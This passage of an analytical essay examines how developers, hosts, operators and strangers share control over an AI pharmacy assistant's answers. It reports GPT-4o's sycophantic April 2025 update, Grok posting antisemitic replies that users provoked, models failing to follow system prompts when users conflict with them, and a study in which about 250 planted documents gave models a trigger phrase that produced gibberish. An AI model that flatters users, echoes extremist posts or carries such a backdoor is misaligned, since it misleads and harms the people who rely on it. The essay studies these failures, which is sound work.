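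Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control acts before or during deployment to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects or repairs them afterwards. On this view, system prompts and training are both forms of control. If a customer talks the assistant out of its instructions, the pharmacy's control has failed. A pharmacist who reads the transcripts the next morning exercises oversight, which may prevent the next mistake but can't change an answer the customer has already read.

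Researchers have measured how often such controls fail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *IHEval*, a set of 3,538 test cases in which instructions from different sources either agree or conflict. Every model tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best openly available model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues tested models on simple formatting conflicts and found that they often failed to give the system prompt priority. The models also followed some kinds of instruction more often than others, regardless of who had given them.

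That preference affects how to interpret a high rate of obedience. Suppose a model likes to write long answers, and the pharmacy's system prompt asks for long answers while the customer asks for short ones. The model's long answer looks like obedience to the pharmacy, but the model might have written a long answer even if the two had swapped requests. Chin and colleagues would call this a foregone conclusion. A fair test has to give each instruction to the operator in some trials and to the user in others, and count how often swapping them changes the answer.

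Stronger models have done better. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. On OpenAI's tests of conflicts between system and user messages, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3, and other OpenAI models scored lower than o3. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the results are better evidence that obedience varies between models than of how well current models obey.

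An operator can also overlook the problem because conflicts are rare. Suppose that customers push for something the pharmacy has forbidden in 1% of its conversations, and that the model follows the system prompt in 48% of those and in all the others. The pharmacy will find that the model obeys the system prompt about 99.5% of the time, although it fails in more than half of the conversations with a conflict. Shepherd's requirement of a well-chosen set of circumstances matters here because those are the conversations the pharmacy's instruction was for.

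### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can change a model's behavior more through training than through a system prompt, but it is hard to produce only the changes they intend. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was meant to make it more helpful. Instead, the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

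*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong with an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

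OpenAI had tested the model before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. In Ashby's terms, the company had a response available but lacked the information it needed to know it should use it.

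After users noticed the problem, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old weights reliably brought back the old behaviour, because OpenAI already knew how that version behaved. It had no comparable way to isolate the behaviour it had wanted from the update and train the model directly to produce it.

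## Servers and data shared with other people

Restoring a model's old weights brings back its old behaviour only if everything around the model is also unchanged. The same weights can produce different answers on a busy server and a quiet one, and an assistant that reads web pages may repeat whatever strangers have written there. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the change affects whether a customer finds out that two medicines are dangerous together.

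### How other people's requests change an answer

Traffic changes the size of a batch, which can change the order in which a chip adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The error in any one sum is usually small, but a model performs billions of additions for every token.

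The number of requests in a batch affects the order of addition because a chip has many cores working at once. When there are many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their results. In the example, a single core adding from left to right gets 1,000. If one core holds the 1,000 and another adds the two 4s, the combined result is 1,010.

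Thinking Machines found that when a language model generates text, the chip doesn't add up its cores' results in the unpredictable order they finish, although engineers often give this as the explanation for varying answers. Repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, and a server that handled exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. The calculation looks random only to the pharmacy, which can't see the other requests. A host that kept good enough records could probably re-create the batch and reproduce the pharmacy's answer, while the pharmacy could only ask again and hope for similar traffic.

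### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines measured how much difference this makes. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

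All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They had reached the point of saying where Feynman was born, and 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" while 8 continued with "New York City". Measured in bits, as for specificity earlier, this split carries

$$0.992\log_2\frac{1}{0.992} + 0.008\log_2\frac{1}{0.008} \approx 0.067 \text{ bits}$$

That is about a quarter of what the random draw carried in version A of the pharmacy case. The complete texts varied much more. Eighty different texts can carry at most $\log_2 80$, or 6.3 bits, and these carried at least 3.7 bits, because no text made up more than 7.8% of the total. So nearly all the variation came after the first split.

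In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again at six per second, with 512 tokens in each answer. Commonly, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most texts diverged almost immediately.

Neither experiment shows that the answers got worse. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct and answer the user's question. Rounding also makes little difference to the pharmacy's question about two medicines, as long as the right answer scores clearly higher. In the original example, "not" has a score of 5 and "safe" has a score of 2. If rounding narrows that gap by 0.01, the assistant still picks "not" at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the chance of the wrong answer rises from 4.74%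 to 4.79%, a change too small for users to notice.

If the two scores were 3.001 and 3.000, the same rounding could determine the answer. But with scores that close, the assistant would give the wrong answer about a dangerous pair of medicines roughly half the time at a temperature of 1, which would be a bigger problem for the pharmacy than server load.

This reassurance is weaker for models that reason at length before they answer, because a small change of wording early in the reasoning can eventually lead to a different conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% at temperature 0, depending on the batch size and on the number and type of chips. An operator that relies on long reasoning therefore can't assume that rounding affects only style.

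### The price of repeatable answers

A host can remove the effect of batch size by making its software add numbers in the same order however many requests there are. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. This is slower, because the chip can no longer use whichever order is fastest. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software and 42 seconds on the faster of two repeatable versions.

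Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to give repeatable results. Qin and colleagues tested these modes by changing one thing at a time about how a server handled a request and checking whether the scores for the next token stayed the same to the last bit. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched for Gemma3-4B, a small model. The researchers tested two versions of each mode, and the table shows the one that uses the same kind of software component as their own system, Vosti.

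| Server software | Other requests in the batch | Prompt split into pieces | Text generated or read back in | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 24% | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| vLLM, repeatable mode | 82% | 0% | 50% | 93% |
| SGLang, ordinary | 27% | 47% | 1% | 14% |
| SGLang, repeatable mode | 86% | 78% | 1% | 64% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repeatable modes did much better on another model, Llama3.1-8B. Both versions of vLLM's mode and one version of SGLang's gave matching results in every comparison. A host that tested its servers with Llama could easily believe it had solved the problem, and then run Gemma without the same protection. Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. The modes may have had a narrower purpose, and a tiny difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged.

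Giving one customer more control over an output by making it repeatable can also slow the server for other customers. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode processed between 24% and 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode on large collections of requests. In a smaller test, a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. But if the eleventh customer required a repeatable answer, all eleven requests had to go through the slower software, and the total fell to about 415.

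Gond and colleagues' system avoids most of this slowdown. It generates text at the usual speed, then checks the tokens in groups of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same during the check. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need repeatable answers, and in the test with eleven requests the server still produced 911 tokens per second. A host could sell this as an option, but an operator can't add it to a server that someone else runs.

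Paying for repeatability makes sense for a pharmacy that wants to investigate complaints, since its staff could send a customer's question again and see the same answer. But that answer could still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a server can meet their definition of determinism while computing the wrong scores, as long as they are always the same wrong scores. A pharmacy has less control over an assistant that gives one dangerous answer 1,000 times than over one that gives a correct answer in 80 different wordings.

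### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 did much more damage than rounding does. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults.

| What went wrong | Models | Started | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long prompts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform |
| Servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
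| Servers sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August | From 4 September |

The routing fault affected only a small share of requests for most of its first month. Even so, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. People who send many requests are much more likely to be affected than the share of misrouted requests suggests. If requests were misrouted independently at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

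Where a customer bought access mattered too. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults didn't affect either service. Two operators with the same model and system prompt could therefore have got answers of different quality because they used different hosts, and neither could have known this when choosing one.

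The third fault came from an approximate method that the servers used to find the most likely tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround that Anthropic added for a related problem in December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround in August, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault was hard to study because it could disappear when they turned on debugging tools. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

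Other people's traffic could change the size of a batch, and with this fault present, some batch sizes could remove the best token from consideration. Anthropic says that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account suggests that it did so on purpose.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Its regular evaluations hadn't detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with a change it had made that day to how it distributed traffic. Anthropic had the most power to correct the answers, but during August it mostly lacked the information it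 needed to do so. Users had some of that information but could do little with it except complain. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

A server can also fail to answer. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages that began within about an hour and a half of each other. According to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, Claude's problems lasted from 6:23 to 9:16 Pacific time. Grok failed at about 6:30 and stayed down for about three and a half hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI traced its trouble to a routing error that began at about 7:43 and applied a fix at 8:17, but later recorded another period of errors.

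On the day of the outages, RTTNews (2026) reported outages at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and speculation that these might explain the other outages. But ITPro found no reported downtime at Azure or at Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the networking company Cloudflare said its own services were working normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that users were also complaining about Google's Gemini, but Google hadn't acknowledged an incident.

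A better candidate is a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. SpaceXAI said that the centre had failed, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company didn't name the partners it apologised to. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI. According to a filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus centres, and either party can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes a later filing that puts the total commitment at up to $120.5 billion.

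The rental agreement and the timing make it plausible that the Memphis failure took down part of Claude along with Grok, but nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a provider. Claude's errors also appear to have started a few minutes before Grok's, which counts slightly against this explanation, although the two companies may have logged the same failure at different speeds. It is even less clear how the Memphis failure could be related to a routing error at OpenAI. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. In that case, the outages would have been connected through demand, not shared equipment. Xinhua reported the following day that no public information confirmed a common cause for all three.

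The uncertainty matters to an operator that wants a backup. Suppose the pharmacy uses two AI services, each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each service's downtime comes from a host they share, both are down for about 44 hours a year. The pharmacy can't tell which case applies unless both companies disclose where their models run. Charlie Dai, a Forrester analyst, similarly complained to ITPro that customers can't assess their risks when several providers fail together and nobody explains why.

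During an outage, the pharmacy can't answer customers through the assistant, but everyone can see the failure. The pharmacy's software can detect that no reply has come and show the customer a phone number, so an operator that has prepared for outages can still do much of what it intended.

### The faulty server in version B

The misconfigured server in version B is more dangerous than an outage because a wrong answer looks like any other answer. To find the fault, the pharmacy would have to test the assistant with questions whose answers it knows. Suppose again that 2% of requests go to the faulty server. At a temperature of 1, the assistant gives the wrong answer to about 4.7% of questions like this one on healthy servers, and the fault raises the overall rate to 6.1%. The pharmacy would need about 1,600 test questions to have an 80% chance of noticing this rise, with a 5% risk of a false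 alarm.

The pharmacy could test much more effectively at temperature 0. On a healthy server, the assistant would then always get this question right, so a single wrong answer would reveal a fault. The pharmacy would need only 149 questions for a 95% chance of reaching the faulty server at least once. Lowering the temperature makes the fault far easier to find because it makes the assistant worse on the faulty server.

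But the pharmacy may be unable to run this test, because some models no longer accept a custom temperature. The test could also miss the fault if the host tends to send each user's requests to the same machine, as Anthropic's routing did in 2025. The pharmacy's 149 questions might then all go to a working server while a customer's question goes to the faulty one.

The host is in a much better position because it can test each server separately. If it asked each server five questions like this one at a temperature of 1, the faulty server would get at least three wrong about 88% of the time. A healthy server would do so about once in a thousand tests. The host can then take the faulty server out of service, which the pharmacy can't do.

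In version B, the pharmacy didn't control the answer to this customer. It had chosen sensible instructions and a suitable model, but on that server these choices no longer led reliably to the right answer, and the pharmacy had no sign that it should switch the assistant off. The host had more control, at least over how long the fault lasted. Its control over this answer depends on whether it was testing its servers that week. If it was relying on complaints, it would eventually learn of the fault from wrong answers like this one.

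### Documents planted in training data

A host can inspect all the servers it owns, but developers can't inspect their training data nearly as thoroughly, because there is too much of it for anyone to read and they don't know most of its authors. The amount of text might seem to protect the model, since each author contributes very little of it.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any size tested produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, the model behaved normally.

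The largest models needed about the same number of planted documents as the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much text. Planted text made up only about 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Because the number needed didn't grow with the amount of training data, collecting more ordinary text doesn't give a developer much protection.

The experiment has limits. Gibberish is a simple effect, and making a model give subtly wrong medical advice might be much harder. Commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion weights, and the researchers didn't know whether the pattern would hold at that size. An attacker also has to get the documents into the developer's collection, and later training might weaken the documents' effect.

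If an attack like this succeeded, the attacker would have quite strong control over some outputs, because they could get gibberish by sending the phrase and an ordinary answer by leaving it out. The pharmacy would be unlikely to notice, since its test questions wouldn't contain the phrase. A developer could search its data for suspicious documents before training, or look for strange behaviour afterwards, but it would have to find something very rare without knowing what to look for.

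### Text about AI, and text that a developer leaves out

Developers train models on text that includes novels about murderous robots and news stories about chatbots that lie, though most people who write about AI don't mean to influence a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether such text affects how a model behaves. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave the models situations in which an AI could choose a good or a bad action.

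Adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, while adding text about badly behaved ones raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but didn't eliminate them.

No single novelist controls a model in this way, and taking down one story about robots would presumably change nothing. The influence comes from the whole body of writing, which nobody coordinates. A developer, however, can change the balance by adding text of its own. Tice and colleagues did this, so their result is evidence of the developer's control at least as much as of the public's influence. It is less clear how far a result from a fairly small model applies to the largest ones, which go through much more post-training.

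Leaving text out of training is a less precise method. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model harder to misuse. The removal lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement, perhaps because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

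Moonshot moved the model towards the result it chose, but not very far. The model became somewhat less useful to attackers, which may be all Moonshot wanted, but its score of 81% suggests that it can still help with serious attacks. Because Moonshot lets others download its models, someone with enough skill and money could also train the missing material back in.

### Posts that shaped Grok's replies

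Text can also change an output long after training has ended. In July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages, some of which praised Hitler. Its developer, then called xAI, apologised and said that an update to the software around the model had restored old instructions for 16 hours. It said the model itself hadn't changed. One of these instructions was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. When a post or the conversation around it contained extremist views, Grok tended to go along with them.

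People had been posting extremist views on X before the update, so the instructions, not the posts alone, explain why Grok's replies changed that week. But the posts do explain why Grok answered one person with hate and another politely. Some users noticed this and wrote posts to provoke bad replies, which gave them a good deal of control over what Grok said next.

xAI couldn't control what people posted, but it could decide how much their posts influenced Grok, and it changed this by removing the old code. It was also in a good position to find the problem. Grok's replies were public, and many people saw them within hours. The pharmacy's assistant talks to one customer at a time, so a wrong answer could go unnoticed for much longer.

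### The altered page in version C

Ordinary changes in shared text rarely prevent operators from achieving their aims. Web pages change every day, but a model trained a month later would still learn that aspirin is a painkiller, because thousands of other pages include that fact. The danger is greatest when very few texts cover a subject. A planted phrase may appear nowhere else in the training data, so no other text would counteract it. In version C, the pharmacy's assistant relied on one page, so a single edit reversed its answer.

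Asking again would probably have helped the customer in version A, but not here, because the assistant would have fetched the same page and repeated the same mistake. It would have done so even on a server with perfectly repeatable arithmetic. Getting the same answer five times might even have made the customer more confident in it.

Checking a second source would have protected the customer if that source didn't copy from the first. Choosing a backup service poses much the same problem, because it may share a host with the main one. The pharmacy could also have kept its own approved copy of the page, but then new warnings would reach customers only after a pharmacist had approved them. A sensible compromise, which would have stopped the stranger's edit, would be to accept new warnings immediately but hold any edit that removes a warning until a pharmacist has checked it.

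The stranger determined what the page said but couldn't stop the pharmacy from checking it. The host's servers worked properly, and the developer couldn't have known the page was now wrong. The pharmacy was best placed to prevent the wrong answer. It had more control in version C than in version B, even though someone changed the page deliberately in C and the server failure in B was accidental. If the page had been a national drug authority's own database with no history of bad edits, the pharmacy would have had less reason to check it but could still have done so.

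## Control divided among several parties

In version C, the pharmacy could have kept the stranger's edit from its customer, but the stranger couldn't have forced the edit on a pharmacy that checked its sources. The two had different kinds of power over the answer. A party can guarantee an output if it can make the output occur whatever anyone else does. It can block an output if it can make sure the output doesn't occur. It can influence an output if it can change how likely the output is, and it may have much influence without being able to guarantee or block anything.

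### What a group can ensure

Coalition logic is a branch of logic about what groups can bring about together. Its basic idea is effectivity, which Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, explains with a simple kind of game. Each party picks an action, and the actions together determine the outcome. A group $C$ can ensure a result $X$ if

$$\exists s_C\ \forall s_{\overline{C}}:\ o(s_C, s_{\overline{C}}) \in X$$

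Here $s_C$ stands for the group's actions, $s_{\overline{C}}$ for everyone else's, and $o$ for the rule that turns actions into outcomes. In words, the group has some combination of actions that leads to $X$ whatever the others do.

Suppose the servers work, the temperature is 0 and the model knows the right answer about the two medicines. The customer gets this answer from the model only if the developer keeps the model running, the pharmacy keeps the assistant switched on and the customer asks. The pharmacy could program in a fixed reply, but then the model wouldn't have written it. Any one of the three parties can block the answer by holding back, but only all three together can guarantee it.

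The vetoes explain why no smaller group is enough. Wang proves that if a group can ensure a result, the people outside it can't ensure the opposite. Otherwise, both sides could act at once, and the answer would have to both appear and not appear. Since the developer can ensure that the model gives no answer, the pharmacy and the customer can't ensure that it gives one, even together. The same is true of a host or a government that can shut the model down.

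Who has a veto depends on how the output is described. The developer can block any answer from its own model. But if the pharmacy has another company's model ready to take over, the developer can't block answers from the pharmacy's assistant. A party that has no substitute to switch to is much more exposed, since the holder of a veto can also use it as leverage. A developer that can withdraw the only suitable model can probably get the pharmacy to accept new terms without withdrawing it.

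Even fewer groups can guarantee an output when it depends partly on chance. One can treat the random draw as an extra player that belongs to no group. At a temperature of 1, the developer, the pharmacy and the customer together can make the right answer likely but can't guarantee it, because the draw may still produce a wrong one. In version B, where a misconfigured server made the wrong answer likely, they would also need the host's cooperation to make the right answer likely.

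Wang uses the term "full inability" for a group that can ensure neither a result nor its opposite, such as a voter who can neither pass a bill nor veto it. The stranger in version C is in this position, because the pharmacy could have checked a second source. Coalition logic therefore puts the stranger in the same category as someone who has never heard of the pharmacy, although the stranger's edit reversed the answer. To ensure a result, the stranger must be able to bring it about "whatever the others do", even if the pharmacy is as careful as possible, but the actual pharmacy wasn't checking that morning.

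Influence needs a separate measure, and a rough one is the gap between the highest and lowest chance of an outcome that a party can produce while everyone else carries on as before. In version A, the pharmacy can move the chance of a wrong answer between about 0.2% and 4.7% by choosing between temperatures of 0.5 and 1, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. In version B, the host can cut the chance on the faulty server from 73% to about 5% by repairing it, a gap of 68 points. Even a large influence can depend entirely on what others do. The stranger's gap is perhaps larger than the pharmacy's or the host's, but it shrinks to almost nothing as soon as the pharmacy begins to check.

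### Knowledge and plans

In coalition logic, a group counts as having a power if a suitable combination of its members' actions exists, even if none of them knows what it is. Wang discusses matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Neither player alone can ensure that the coins match or that they differ, but together they can ensure either.

A developer and a pharmacy can be in a similar position if the model returns a dose as a bare number and the pharmacy's software adds the unit. The customer sees the right dose only if both companies assume the same unit. If one means micrograms and the other means milligrams, the dose is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Together they can get it right, but if each picked one of these units by tossing a coin, they would get it wrong half the time, and it would be odd to say that they jointly controlled the dose.

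The parties lack information, but they don't need much. The developer can publish the unit, and the pharmacy can then adapt its software even if the developer never learns that the pharmacy exists. Published rules, such as OpenAI's ranking of instructions, similarly let thousands of operators fit their choices to a developer's.

Sometimes the parties don't need to know about each other's safeguards. For example, if a developer and an operator each run a filter that blocks dangerous answers, each filter is useful whether or not the other exists.

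At other times a group has all the information it needs, but the members who could act on it don't have it. In August 2025, Claude's users knew that its answers had got worse, and Anthropic was able to repair the servers. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011), for example, extends coalition logic to cover this kind of problem. If the members of a group pooled their information, the group could know things that no single member knows.

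Joint control seems to need only that each party's choices reliably fit the others', not that the parties have a common plan in the full sense. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, their detailed plans fit, and they both know this. A pharmacy and a developer with thousands of other customers rarely have anything like that, which may matter to whether they act together. For joint control, though, their choices do have to keep fitting as things change. If the developer changes the unit without telling anyone, the pharmacy's knowledge of it will be out of date.

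### Degrees of responsibility

After an output has occurred, people often want to know how much each party had to do with it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for this. If a party's act is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. These changes must leave the outcome as it was for as long as the act itself stays in place. If the act isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

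Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote made the difference, but if five other voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So $k$ is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, $k$ is 0 and each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1.

Now suppose the assistant drafts a harmful answer, and the developer's filter and the pharmacy's filter check it at the same moment and both block it. Switching off either filter alone would have changed nothing, because the other would still have blocked the draft. If one filter had let the draft through, the other would have been decisive. Each filter is therefore one change away from being decisive, which gives it a degree of 1/2.

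A case with two failures gives the same figure. Suppose the faulty server in version B has been giving a wrong answer about the two medicines for a week, and the pharmacy's software has stored that answer to save time. To stop the error, the host has to repair the server and the pharmacy has to delete the stored answer. If only the host acts, customers still get the stored answer, and if only the pharmacy acts, the server produces the same wrong answer again. Suppose neither acts, and another customer reads the wrong answer. Each failure would have been decisive if the other party had done its part. That is one change, so each failure again has a degree of 1/2.

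| Arrangement | What happens | Degree for each party |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter is enough to block the answer | Both block it | 1/2 |
| Either filter is enough to block the answer | Both let it through | 1 |
| Both parties must act to repair the fault | Both act | 1 |
| Both parties must act to repair the fault | Neither acts | 1/2 |

These degrees add up to 2 in two of the rows, so they aren't shares of control. They also don't identify the most important party, because everyone who could have blocked the answer on their own gets the same degree. In version D, where the developer left an old model running although a corrected one was ready, the developer's inaction has a degree of 1 if the corrected model would have answered properly. The customer's question also has a degree of 1, because without it there would have been no answer.

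The order of the filters also matters. If they run one after the other, the developer's filter may block the draft before the pharmacy's filter sees it. Chockler and Halpern consider a similar case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw has a degree of 0, although his rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy's filter has a degree of 0. Removing it on that basis would be a mistake, because it would still catch anything the developer's filter missed. Chockler and Halpern note that a designer who wants a system to survive failures should avoid components with a high degree, since a component with a degree of 1 can change the outcome alone.

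Their degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what people knew, so they add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected, given the possibilities it considered before acting. In a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet, the person with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If they all think that each of the ten is equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

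In the repair case, suppose the pharmacy was 90% sure that the host would repair the server. If the host did, the pharmacy's failure to delete the stored answer would have a degree of 1, and otherwise 1/2. Its degree of blame is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.95$$

A pharmacy that was certain the host would do nothing gets only 0.5. The lower number seems right given that the pharmacy had less reason to think deleting the answer would help, but the calculation leaves out that it could also have phoned the host. Chockler and Halpern don't offer either number as a measure of moral fault, because neither reflects intentions or what else a party could have done.

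### When neither failure made a difference

In the repair case, the host and the pharmacy could each cite the other's neglect as a defence. The pharmacy can correctly say that deleting the stored answer wouldn't have helped the customer, and the host can say the same about repairing the server. If both defences succeed, each company escapes the accusation only because the other also neglected its work.

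*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) discusses a case with the same structure. A chemical leak is about to cause an explosion, which can be prevented only if two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, but each knows what to do. Both decide to keep reading their magazines instead, and the explosion follows.

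In a variant with only one worker, a safety mechanism should press the other button, but that button sticks. Sartorio thinks the worker who reads a magazine is responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself. With two workers, each is responsible for the explosion, because two wrongs that together lead to a harm shouldn't cancel each other out.

Sartorio then argues that the worker's failure didn't cause the explosion in either case. Pressing the button wouldn't have prevented the explosion while the other button was stuck. If the failure still counted as a cause, someone who stays on the beach while a child drowns would cause the death even if sharks would have stopped any rescue, and a doctor who doesn't operate on an inoperable tumour would cause the patient's death. Almost any omission would then count as a cause of whatever came after it. What the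 first worker's failure causes also shouldn't depend on whether the other button stays up because of a jam or because of a lazy colleague, so it isn't a cause in the second case either. Sartorio concludes that people can be responsible for outcomes they didn't cause.

Chockler and Halpern's measure instead treats the worker's failure as a cause in both cases and assigns it a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since in each case one change, pressing the other button, would have made the failure decisive. To get Sartorio's verdict on the variant, someone would have to exclude the possibility that the button didn't stick. The definition allows people to exclude unreasonable possibilities, but it is reasonable to suppose that a safety mechanism works.

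Sartorio (2023) later suggested in *A good cause* that the cause in such cases may be a looser fact, which in the repair case would be that either the host or the pharmacy failed to act. If that had been false, both would have acted and the customer would have got the right answer. The fact that both failed doesn't make the same difference, because without it one of them might still have failed and the error would have continued. The proposal explains how two parties can make a difference together when neither does alone. But a similar "either… or" fact holds when the other button is stuck, so something else must explain why a jam excuses the worker and a colleague's laziness doesn't.

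As a claim about control, the objection that neither failure made a difference is weaker than it looks. It is true of each party taken separately. But each had a veto over the repair and used it, and together they could have guaranteed the repair. They also had a week, whereas the workers had two seconds. A pharmacy that can phone the host can do more than delete a stored answer, because it can also make it more likely that the host acts. The longer the parties have to contact each other, the less either can rely on the other's failure as an excuse. (Political theorists call the general difficulty of holding individuals to account for joint results the problem of many hands.)

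### Power in reserve

In version D, the developer could have changed the output but didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought someone in such a position can still be guiding what happens. He imagined a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and may never touch the controls. The driver is still guiding the car because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

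A developer that monitors its model's answers and leaves the model alone because they are good seems to be guiding it in the same way. The developer in version D could have intervened, but it isn't clear that it was prepared to. On Frankfurt's view, it had control if its staff were tracking the mistakes and would have switched models once they became frequent enough. If nobody was paying attention, it was like a driver asleep with a foot near the brake, and it lacked control even though it could have switched models that morning.

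Frankfurt (1969) gives a more famous example in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as if Black hadn't been there.

Suppose a developer's filter would replace any wrong answer about the two medicines with the right one, but the assistant answers correctly without help. The filter guaranteed that the customer would get the right answer, but it didn't produce that answer. So a party can guarantee a result without being its source. Some critics object that Black could only know in advance what Jones would decide if something had already settled Jones's decision. A filter avoids this difficulty because it can check the finished draft,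 but it then guarantees what the customer reads rather than what the model writes.

Judged by this example, the developer's power to switch models in version D isn't enough to make the developer the source of the wrong answer. But the developer did more than Black, because it also trained the model that gave the answer. It also knew about the fault and didn't intervene, whereas Black didn't intervene because Jones was doing what Black wanted.

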